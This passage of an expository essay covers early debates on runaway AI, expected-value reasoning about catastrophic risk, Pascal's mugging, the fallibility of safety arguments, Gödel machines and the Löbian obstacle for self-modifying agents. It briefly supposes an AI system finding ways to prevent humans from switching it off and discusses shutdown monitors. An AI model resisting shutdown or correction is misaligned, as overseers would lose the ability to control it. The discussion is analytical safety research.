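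McAllester chaired the group that reported scepticism about runaway AI, yet he thought runaway AI was coming. This doesn't make the report inaccurate, because "overall skepticism" leaves room for dissenters, but a reader could not have learned from it that McAllester was one of them. Critics who came across the report later asked whether the chairs would have mentioned a minority that found an intelligence explosion plausible. They also complained that the panel had published nothing to justify its confidence. That complaint seems right to me, judging by the interim report.

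*Singularity Hypotheses* printed two commentaries with the report. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment that no breakthrough had come. Arel thought one might still come fairly soon, perhaps from neuroscience, which had already inspired methods such as "deep machine learning". Arel added that dismissing the radical scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was friendlier to the report and agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important. Vinge also thought the singularity didn't need lone voices calling attention to it, because more and more people would work on it, mostly for happy reasons.

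In the same book, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued the opposite case in *Intelligence Explosion*, splitting it into three claims and reviewing the evidence on each. They claimed that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would have a good chance of following, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Unlike the panel's readers, someone who disagrees with the chapter has a list of claims and can say which one is wrong.

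### The case for the panel

The panel had sound reasons to doubt that anything dramatic was close. Good's deadline for an ultraintelligent machine had passed nine years earlier without one. Vinge had already relayed a complaint from the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Researchers called the field's pace somewhat disappointing.

In his undated slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later explained how limited AI systems were at the time. Researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that assumed something else would supply the perceptions, but robots could not really see or hear. Even the self-driving car Stanley drove around "blind" in 2005. Warnings about runaway AI came from outside the field, and panel members found them alarmist. They favoured careful study but saw no great urgency.

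Although the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, it still asked for research on the possibility and on verification. Its warning about malware has also held up well. Cybersecurity is now a major area of risk from AI, according to the 2026 study summarised in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

But slow progress is evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, and much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. It soon proved a poor guide even to timing. According to Selman's slides, the mood among many AI researchers changed about five years after the panel, when machine perception finally began to work. The core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on them, and the field did not expect the advance.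 The panel's judgement was reasonable for the next few years, but the panel was considering the long term.

### From the panel to a research agenda

Selman also explained in his slides why verification looked more promising than a ban. The biologists of 1975 could contain their experiments physically and prohibit the worst of them. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but could hardly restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed. It would be easier to agree on safeguards that keep a system's behaviour within acceptable boundaries, such as provable constraints or separate AI modules that watch the system as it runs. He noted that new or unpredictable environments are hard to characterise, which is the problem of the missing lamps and drivers on a much larger scale.

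Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too large for one study, and in 2014 persuaded Stanford University to host a century-long series of studies. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) proposed a new report every five years and listed topics to cover. One was the "specification and verification of ranges of desired or safe behaviors", including behaviour in situations that nobody foresaw. Horvitz suggested combining theorem proving, program verification and decision theory, and asked whether a system could recognise when it didn't know enough to act, and then ask people for help.

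In 2009 the panel had wanted to tell the public that loss of control was unlikely, but in 2014 Horvitz treated it as a separate topic and asked whether it was possible, how it might come about, and what people could do to make it less likely. Research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or how to prevent them. Horvitz also wrote that advances in verification would bear on concerns about loss of control. He still expected the harm from delays in using valuable AI, in medicine for example, to outweigh the concerns that some people had raised.

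According to AI100, Sheila McIlraith, a member of the 2009 panel, now chairs the committee that oversees the study. The study's third report came out in November 2026. According to Smith, its main findings include that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging, and that even five years ago few people predicted where AI would be today.

In 2015 an open letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and the research priorities that accompanied it mentioned the AAAI panel as an earlier effort in the same spirit. The document divided the work of making AI systems robust into four areas, all of which apply to the traffic lights:

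- **Verification** asks whether the system has the properties its designers specified. The crossing passes, since both lights are never green at once.
- **Validity** asks whether a system that meets its specification might still do something nobody wants. The crossing fails, because of the cars that enter late on yellow.
- **Security** asks whether someone could manipulate the system on purpose. The four-state check can't answer this, because its model contains no attacker.
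- **Control** asks whether people can still correct the system once it is running. An engineer can switch off a traffic light, but a more capable system might find ways to prevent that.

Proof can help with all four, but only after someone has identified the danger and written it down. An engineer who notices the problem with late cars can add a few seconds of red to the specification and verify the new version. A model can also include an attacker with stated powers, or an off switch that must always work. The proof doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to write down, and for a machine cleverer than its designers, that may be most of them.

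## Whether improbable catastrophes and utopias are worth guarding against

The AAAI panel reported a "low likelihood" of an intelligence explosion and suggested turning attention to shorter-term problems. That advice doesn't follow from the low likelihood alone, because whether people may neglect an unlikely outcome also depends on how bad or good it would be and on the resources needed to change its probability. A house has well under a one per cent chance of catching fire in a given year, but its owner still buys a smoke alarm, because a fire would be terrible and the alarm is cheap.

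### The expected-value argument

The usual way to combine these considerations is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives an expected value. The American judge Richard Posner applied this to disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, Posner proposed that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. That amount is a ceiling, since only a programme that removes the whole risk is worth that much, and one that halves the risk is worth half as much.

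Posner used the example of an asteroid. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate that a large asteroid has about a one in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in any year. If the impact would kill everybody, the most it is worth spending each year to prevent it depends on whose lives are counted and how much value each is given.

| Who counts | Value of each life | Cost of extinction | Most worth spending per year |
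| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion people alive now | $50,000 | $400 trillion | $400,000 |
| 8 billion people alive now | $10 million | $80 quadrillion | $80 million |
| 3 quadrillion future people | $50,000 | $150 quintillion | $150 billion |

American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. When Posner wrote, the United States spent about $4 million a year on detecting asteroids. That is too much by the first row and far too little by the second, even though neither row counts people not yet born.

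The figures in the last row come from RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) and assume that humanity would otherwise last another 50 million years. The article reports a much larger figure of $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the world economy, which would follow from an annual risk of one in 200,000. It calls this sum preposterous, and nobody could spend it. But the formula gives only the value of removing the risk, and finding the dangerous asteroids costs far less.

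*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimated that asteroid defence would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Such a low figure could arise if, for example, $20 billion halved a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and humanity would otherwise have 10 billion people for 1.6 million years. That future would contain 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life, so raising its probability by 5 × 10⁻⁷ would save 8 billion years of life on average, at $2.50 each.

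The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument much further. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considered how many people could live if civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, a huge collection of galaxies that includes our own. With 10¹³ stars and ten billion people around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every second of delay in settling it therefore loses over ten trillion potential lives.

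Despite the apparent case for haste, Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put reducing existential risk first. An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to curtail its potential drastically and permanently. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, raising the chance that it does so by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years of delay.

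Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* makes the argument without assuming space travel. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 100 million lives on average.

### Utopias and the cost of delay

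The same arithmetic applies to improbable good outcomes. Kurzweil predicted that people will merge with machines and escape ageing. Bostrom argued that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody should give breakthroughs of this kind less than, say, a 1% chance of happening in our lifetimes, however unlikely they seem. If a breakthrough gave someone a million good years, a 1% chance of it would be worth 10,000 years on average, whereas sudden extinction would take only about 40 years from the average person alive today.

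This calculation assumes that the millionth year of life is worth as much as the first. Bostrom noted that extra money brings diminishing returns, since billionaires don't seem vastly happier than people of modest means. Vinge worried that a very long-lived mind would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, which is a reason to doubt that later years of life would be worth as much as earlier ones.

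How cautious to be depends on whose interests count. Suppose a new technology will bring either utopia or extinction, the chance of utopia is already high, and people can wait a year to make the technology safer. About 0.75% of the people alive today will die during that year, so someone who cares only about them should wait only if waiting raises the chance of utopia by at least about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who counts everybody who might live over the next billion years should wait even if the gain is one in a billion. (Both calculations ignore the ordinary years people live while waiting, which are worth little next to a utopia.) The two thresholds differ by a factor of several million, even if both people agree on every fact about the technology.

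Delaying AI might deprive people of cures for their diseases, whereas deflecting an asteroid doesn't require anyone to give up a utopia. So high stakes alone don't settle whether to be cautious. Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" can obscure this. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that people usually use the phrase to mean the loss from extinction, whereas Bostrom's title refers to the loss from delay.

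### Pascal's mugging

When stakes are this large, a tiny probability can determine a decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people (quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging*).

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it. A fourth arrow makes the number too large for any useful comparison.

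The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that the threat is real may not be small enough to ignore. A common way to assign probabilities before seeing evidence is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. An extra arrow might add eight bits, which divides the probability by 256 but multiplies the number of victims by vastly more. So whatever good the five dollars could do elsewhere, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough that the expected harm outweighs it.

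Bostrom retold the story in 2009 with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. The offer is worth 100 days on average and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

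Philosophers call a theory fanatical, or reckless, if it implies that a large enough finite prize can always make a gamble better than a guaranteed outcome, however good that outcome is and however small the chance of winning (as long as it isn't zero). Expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

This need not discredit worries about AI. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that people sometimes apply the label to any case with high stakes, but a mugging also requires a tiny probability. In surveys, researchers' median estimates of the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI have been around 5%. A government that accepts anything near this figure can take the risk seriously without a special theory of tiny probabilities.

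Even if the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, a single researcher or donor might change it by only one part in a billion. On the EA Forum, this has been compared to voting. A single vote will almost certainly not decide an election, but few people think that someone who votes for the good of the country has fallen for a Pascal's mugging. The comparison seems right when many small efforts add up to a large effect, but it is much less convincing for a project that will almost certainly fail however many people join it.

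### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of it in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. People often justify following expected value by saying that it works well over many gambles, because the results average out. Monton objects that people live only once, and not long enough to repeat a gamble with a tiny chance of success until they win.

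Nicholas Smith argued in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* that any sensible rule must tolerate small errors, because people have limited time and can't work out probabilities with unlimited precision. Every theory lets people ignore outcomes with probability zero. To tolerate errors, in his view, a theory must also let them ignore outcomes whose probability is below some small number ε.

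Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replied that this tolerance would eventually justify ignoring every probability. "Ignore anything below ε" is itself a rule, so people must be free to apply it imprecisely and ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on. Smith prefers to let the threshold vary from one decision to another, and Wilkinson notes that this version doesn't rule out fanaticism. Against Monton, Wilkinson argued that moral decisions aren't confined to one life. Many people make small gambles for the good of others, and the results can average out. This reply works for charities, but less well for extinction, because humanity can go extinct only once.

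The threshold is also hard to apply in practice, because whether a risk falls below it can depend on the period considered. Suppose we ignore risks below one in a hundred million. The asteroid's risk of one in a billion per year is below the threshold, but its risk over a century, one in ten million, is above it. The same problem applies to seatbelts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, and suggests treating the decision to buckle up for one drive as part of a general commitment to wearing a seatbelt. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to devise a view that dismisses mainstream work on the long-term future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

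Even when the period is fixed, the result can depend on how finely you describe the outcomes. Suppose someone offers you a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If you ignored each of them, you would ignore the whole offer.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, fix that last fault by discounting only outcomes so good or so bad that the chance of anything at least as extreme is below the threshold. But then creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it. They mainly argue that every rule for small probabilities has a drawback.

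Imagine you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of winning by only a tenth of a per cent, so each seems well worth making. But after 50,000 swaps, your ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

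There are only three ways to respond. You can refuse some swap no matter how much the devil raises the prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. You can make every swap, which is reckless. Or you can deny that the last ticket must be better than the first just because each ticket is better than the one before it.

Timidity has odd consequences. The most natural reason for refusing a swap is that there is a limit to how good things can get. If the total value of the world has such a limit, the importance of saving lives today depends on how close the world already is to it, and so on how many people lived happily in the distant past or in remote galaxies. Wilkinson adapts an old objection from population ethics, that one might have to research ancient Egypt before deciding what to do now, and argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces some form of this problem.

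Wilkinson also gives reasons to distrust the intuition that fanaticism is absurd. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. These findings are good evidence that people neglect risks of 1% when they shouldn't, but they don't show whether neglecting a risk of one in 10²⁰ is a mistake.

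Recklessness has consequences that are at least as odd. If a tiny chance of a sufficiently large finite prize beats any certain good, then so does a tiny chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could build a superb but finite utopia and are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. If those descendants were reckless, they would probably still spend almost everything looking for it. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that we already face this problem, because nobody can completely rule out infinite value, and it would be suspiciously convenient if the tiny chances of our actions bringing it about always cancelled out.

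None of these philosophers has found a comfortable solution, but we can decide about a risk of 5%, or even 0.1%, without one. A 0.1% risk of extinction means an expected 8 million deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. Discounting tiny probabilities need not undermine the long-term case either, as a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* explains. The dispute matters most to people who think the risk is minute and want to act anyway because the stakes are enormous.

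### Whether the numbers deserve any trust

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, argued that nobody should take a poorly supported expected-value estimate literally. Before seeing an estimate, we already have some idea of how much good actions of that kind usually do. The less support the estimate has, the closer we should stay to that idea.

Suppose our prior belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Somebody then estimates the value as X, with errors that also follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation of those errors is as large as X itself. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives a new best guess of

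X / (1 + X²)

An estimate of 1 leads to a best guess of 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001. Beyond a certain point, a bigger claim with equally vague support lowers the best guess, so someone reasoning this way would not pay the mugger.

The result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. If a few actions do thousands of times more good than typical ones, as many people who study charities believe, then the prior should have a fatter tail and large estimates will shrink less. Better evidence also reduces the shrinkage, so Karnofsky's argument is a reason to do research that would make the estimates more reliable. The argument applies to reassuring estimates as well as alarming ones, so a very low probability with little evidence behind it should also move towards the prior.

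David Thorstad, a philosopher, disputes the size of the stakes. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he considers what follows if extinction is a serious risk in every century, not just this one. Let r be the risk in each century and v the value of one century of human life. If humanity gets through the present century, the total it can then expect, including this century, is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

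Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of getting this total, v/r, by r. The gain is r × v/r = v, which is one century's worth of value. It is the same at any level of risk, because a higher r means more danger now but also a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel.

The stakes are astronomical only if the risk is very low in later centuries. If it falls to one in a million per century after this one, surviving this century gives humanity an expected future of about a million centuries, and each percentage point of risk removed now adds about 10,000 centuries to that expectation. Bostrom's billion years on Earth are 10 million centuries, and even with a risk of one in 10 million per century, humanity has only about a 37% chance of lasting that long. Some people expect advanced AI to make the world permanently safe, but that prediction needs its own evidence.

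Thorstad's argument seems to me strong against enormous numbers like Bostrom's, but much weaker against ordinary concern about extinction. With a risk of one in six per century, removing a single percentage point is still worth 6% of a century of human life, or about 600 million lives if a century contains ten billion.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI can guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from orbits and craters. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory that predicts it, so estimates rest mostly on judgement. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend policies that help whether or not the feared outcome is likely. They favour building resilience, for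 example through stronger cyber defences and better incident reporting. They worry that drastic measures, such as restricting advanced AI to a few developers, would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

They are right that the probability estimates have little support. But that doesn't make the probability zero, and a government that does nothing is also assuming a probability. Resilience is a good answer to damage that people can repair, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, and it may also stop a small failure from growing into a large one, but it can't help after an extinction. Research on verification passes their test fairly well, because reliable software would be useful even if runaway AI is impossible.

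### When the argument for safety is wrong

Ord and colleagues asked whether to believe a small probability, whereas the cases so far were about deciding what to do with one. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which smashes protons together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The main fear about an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), was "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

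Suppose a report says that the probability of such a catastrophe is one in a billion. That is really the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Say the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

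P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's figure would barely reduce the total.

| Probability according to the report | Total probability |
| --- | --- |
| one in a million | 2.0 in a million |
| one in a billion | 1.001 in a million |
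| one in a trillion | 1.000001 in a million |
| zero | 1 in a million |

The chance that a paper contains a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.

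The arguments about colliders had flaws too. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that, on one set of assumptions, a team of physicists put the risk from RHIC below one in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After Adrian Kent pointed out problems in the analysis, the team changed the bound to one in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable.

Another analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument fails. It also relied on cosmic rays having produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars we can see. Max Tegmark and Bostrom later found a gap in this reasoning. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet that has survived, even in a universe where most planets don't,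 so our survival is weaker evidence than it looks. RHIC had run for five years before they noticed this. When they corrected for the effect, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held even though the argument was flawed, which is why the formula needs a separate estimate of how likely disaster is when the argument fails.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking at Oxford mentioned probabilities of catastrophe below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the LHC. The paper points out that the safety assessment is far more likely than that to contain an error, so the possibility of error accounts for most of the total risk.

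Ord and colleagues calculated that if the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody had justified such a low figure, and they wanted further analysis before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

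One objection is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no known way for a pencil to do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the estimated risk rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

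They don't conclude that safety arguments are useless. The LHC's defenders had combined several, each covering some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Established theories imply that small black holes evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, such black holes should still keep their electric charge, and charged ones produced by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and, if they were dangerous, destroyed it long ago. If that is wrong too, the survival of dense stars that cosmic rays also strike shows that any remaining black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

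### The limit this puts on a proof

A formal proof is an extreme case of a reassuring report. It establishes that a violation of the specification is impossible if all its assumptions are true, so P(X | A) is zero. This leaves

P(X) = P(X | not A) P(not A)

Nobody should be more confident in the system's safety than this product allows, however good the proof is. Engineers who are 99.9% sure of a proof and so allow for a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure are setting the first factor to one.

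Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into its theory, its model and its calculations. Machine checking mainly helps with calculations. Improving the checker will not reveal burnt-out lamps or late cars at the crossing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model or specification is inadequate, and a one in a million chance that the checker has accepted a bad proof. A checker a thousand times more reliable would lower the total chance of a flaw from about 1.0001% to 1.0000001%.

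A second safeguard reduces the risk much more. If a monitor that can shut the system down also has a 1% chance of failing when it is needed, and fails independently of the proof, both fail only once in 10,000 cases. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason not to assume that independence, especially if the same engineers designed both safeguards.

The collider comparison may understate the risk from AI. A physicist's mistake doesn't make particle collisions more dangerous, but a capable AI system searches many possible actions for ones that achieve its goal, and that search may lead it to behaviour the proof failed to cover. The chance of disaster when the argument is flawed could then be far above one in a thousand.

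A self-improving system needs a new safety argument whenever it changes something the old one relied on. If each new argument independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the first thousand is flawed.

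## Systems that change themselves only after a proof, 2003 to 2016

A self-improving system could try to supply each new safety argument itself, by changing its code only after formally proving that the change is worth making. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such a system, which can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how to write formal statements about their own provability.

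### How a Gödel machine works

Suppose a Gödel machine runs the crossing. Its initial program has two parts, which share the computer's time. One part controls the lights and can be as crude as the four rules. The other is a proof searcher, which starts from axioms that the designers wrote into the program. Besides ordinary mathematics and probability theory, the axioms describe:

- **The hardware**, meaning how each instruction changes the computer's memory.
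- **The initial program itself.** This isn't circular, because a program can contain code that prints the whole program.
- **The environment**, such as how traffic responds to the lights. The axioms may only give a set of possible probability distributions.
- **The utility function**, which defines success. For the crossing, it might be the expected number of cars that get through in the rest of the machine's life, minus a large penalty for each collision.

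The searcher runs small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A technique can add a line to a proof only by stating an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what the machine's memory currently contains. So no technique can write an invalid proof, although the axioms may be wrong.

A technique can also write a candidate program that would change the machine's software. The machine runs the candidate only after it has proved a "target theorem" of the form

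u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t)

where u is the expected utility. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps its present software, which goes on searching for other candidates. Once it has the proof, it checks that time t hasn't passed and hands control to the candidate, which may rewrite everything, including the searcher and the axioms.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Suppose the machine has a million seconds left to run and earns one point a second. It finds a candidate that takes 1,000 seconds to install, then earns two points a second and stops all further searching. Switching would earn 1,998,000 points, almost twice what the present software would earn if it never changed.

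That isn't enough for the target theorem, because the present software might change. If after an hour it would find a program that earns three points a second, waiting earns about 2,990,000 points, and switching now is a mistake unless the candidate keeps the search going. In that case, the machine can switch now and still adopt the better program later.

Schmidhuber's theorem applies to any utility function that can be formalised, provided the axioms are consistent. Under these conditions, every change the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that starting the change has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is short because the target theorem already makes this comparison. Not switching leaves open every candidate the searcher might find later, so a proof that switching is better accounts for them all.

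The theorem's guarantee of global optimality is weaker than it sounds. It proves only that adopting the new program is better than continuing with the present searcher, not that the new program is the best one possible. A machine with a different searcher might make a different change, which would also count as globally optimal.

Schmidhuber used the same reasoning to answer two common worries. One is that a later change might be destructive. The proof for the first change already has to show that it is worthwhile given all the later changes it leads to. The other worry is that the machine might give itself a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing. It can't, because it judges the new function by the old one. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues (2016) similarly found that the ability to self-modify is harmless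 for a utility-maximising agent if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its changes and judges the future by its current utility function.

But the proof requirement is not necessarily permanent. If the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, it may delete the proof searcher to save time.

### Why the proofs may not come

Some useful changes have no proof, so the machine ignores them. The halting problem shows that even sound axioms can't prove every truth about programs, and the unprovable truths may include target theorems. Schmidhuber replied that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. But people often adopt a change because it worked in tests, and in the 1990s Schmidhuber had built learners that undid changes to themselves unless rewards came faster afterwards.

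Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The searcher spends a fraction K⁻ⁿ of its time on each technique of n instructions, where K is the number of different instructions available. Schmidhuber proved that this search is slower than the best technique by at most a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If K is 16, a technique of 20 instructions gets one step in every 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴. At a billion steps a second, that is one step every 38 million years. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow searcher had proved that the replacement was worthwhile.

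### Why the guarantee depends on the axioms

Consistency also seems too weak, because consistent axioms can be false. Suppose one axiom is that no cars come from the east at night. The machine might then correctly prove that it should keep the north–south light green until morning, and a driver arriving from the east would wait all night.

The machine can record its sensor readings as facts, and the reading "car from the east, 3 a.m." contradicts the axiom. The machine could then prove anything from the contradiction, including the target theorem for every candidate program, however bad. Schmidhuber noted that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these conflicts, since an unlikely event doesn't contradict a prediction that gave it a small chance.

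Some assumptions are harder to remove. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a proof-based agent must assume some prior distribution over environments, and that it must assume its memory is reliable even to compute a correlation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that an agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to fit inside that world, which means a machine at the crossing can't have axioms for every driver.

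### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber suggests that some changes may be easy to justify, such as one that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner helps only if acting on them is a good idea. To show that it is, the machine has to prove something about the reliability of its own proofs, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what it can prove about that.

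Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. In symbols:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

T can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □P → P seems a modest claim, meaning only that T doesn't prove P if P is false. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

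To prove Löb's theorem, assume that T proves □P → P. Gödel's method lets us build a sentence L that T proves is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".

1. T proves L → (□L → P), by the way we built L.
2. T can also prove the matching statement about what is provable: □L → (□□L → □P).
3. A proof can be checked mechanically, and T can prove that checking works, so T proves □L → □□L. Together with step 2, this gives □L → □P.
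4. We assumed □P → P, so T proves □L → P.
5. But L is equivalent to □L → P, so T proves L.
6. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. By step 4, it proves P.

### Why an agent can't license its equal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-modification in work they refined at Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshops. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones, like tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise such agents fails, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

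For example, a controller A₁ might have the goal G that the two lights are never green at once. It performs an action only if the theory T proves that the action leads to G. One possible action is to hand the crossing over to A₂, a faster controller that follows the same rule with the same theory T.

By reading A₂'s code, A₁ can prove that

if A₂ performs action b, then □(b → G).

To approve A₂, it needs to prove that

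if A₂ performs action b, then G.

The missing step is from □(b → G) to b → G, for every action b that A₂ might choose. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only for actions it can already prove safe.

A₁ can't deal with the other actions by showing that A₂ won't perform them. Suppose b is "turn both lights green". A₂ performs b only if T proves that b is safe, so A₁ would have to prove that no such proof exists. But an inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that T doesn't prove something would show that T is consistent, and T can't prove its own consistency. A₁ therefore can't rule out that T is inconsistent and that A₂ will find a "proof" that b is safe.

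A₁ can still approve A₂ after checking every action that A₂ might take. That could work for a traffic light, but there is little point in building a cleverer successor if A₁ has to make all of A₂'s decisions beforehand. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) states that accepting one judgement by another agent is much easier than affirming in advance every judgement it might make.

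Oddly, A₁ routinely acts on proofs in T but can't approve another agent for doing the same.

### Successors with weaker theories

We can't fix this by adding an axiom to T stating that everything the enlarged theory proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory would then prove every statement, including false ones.

We can, however, add the assumption "everything T proves is true" to T and call the result T₁. T₁ is stronger than T and can prove that everything T proves is true, but it can't prove the same about itself. Adding "everything T₁ proves is true" gives T₂, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The fifth successor uses T and can't approve a successor of equal strength.

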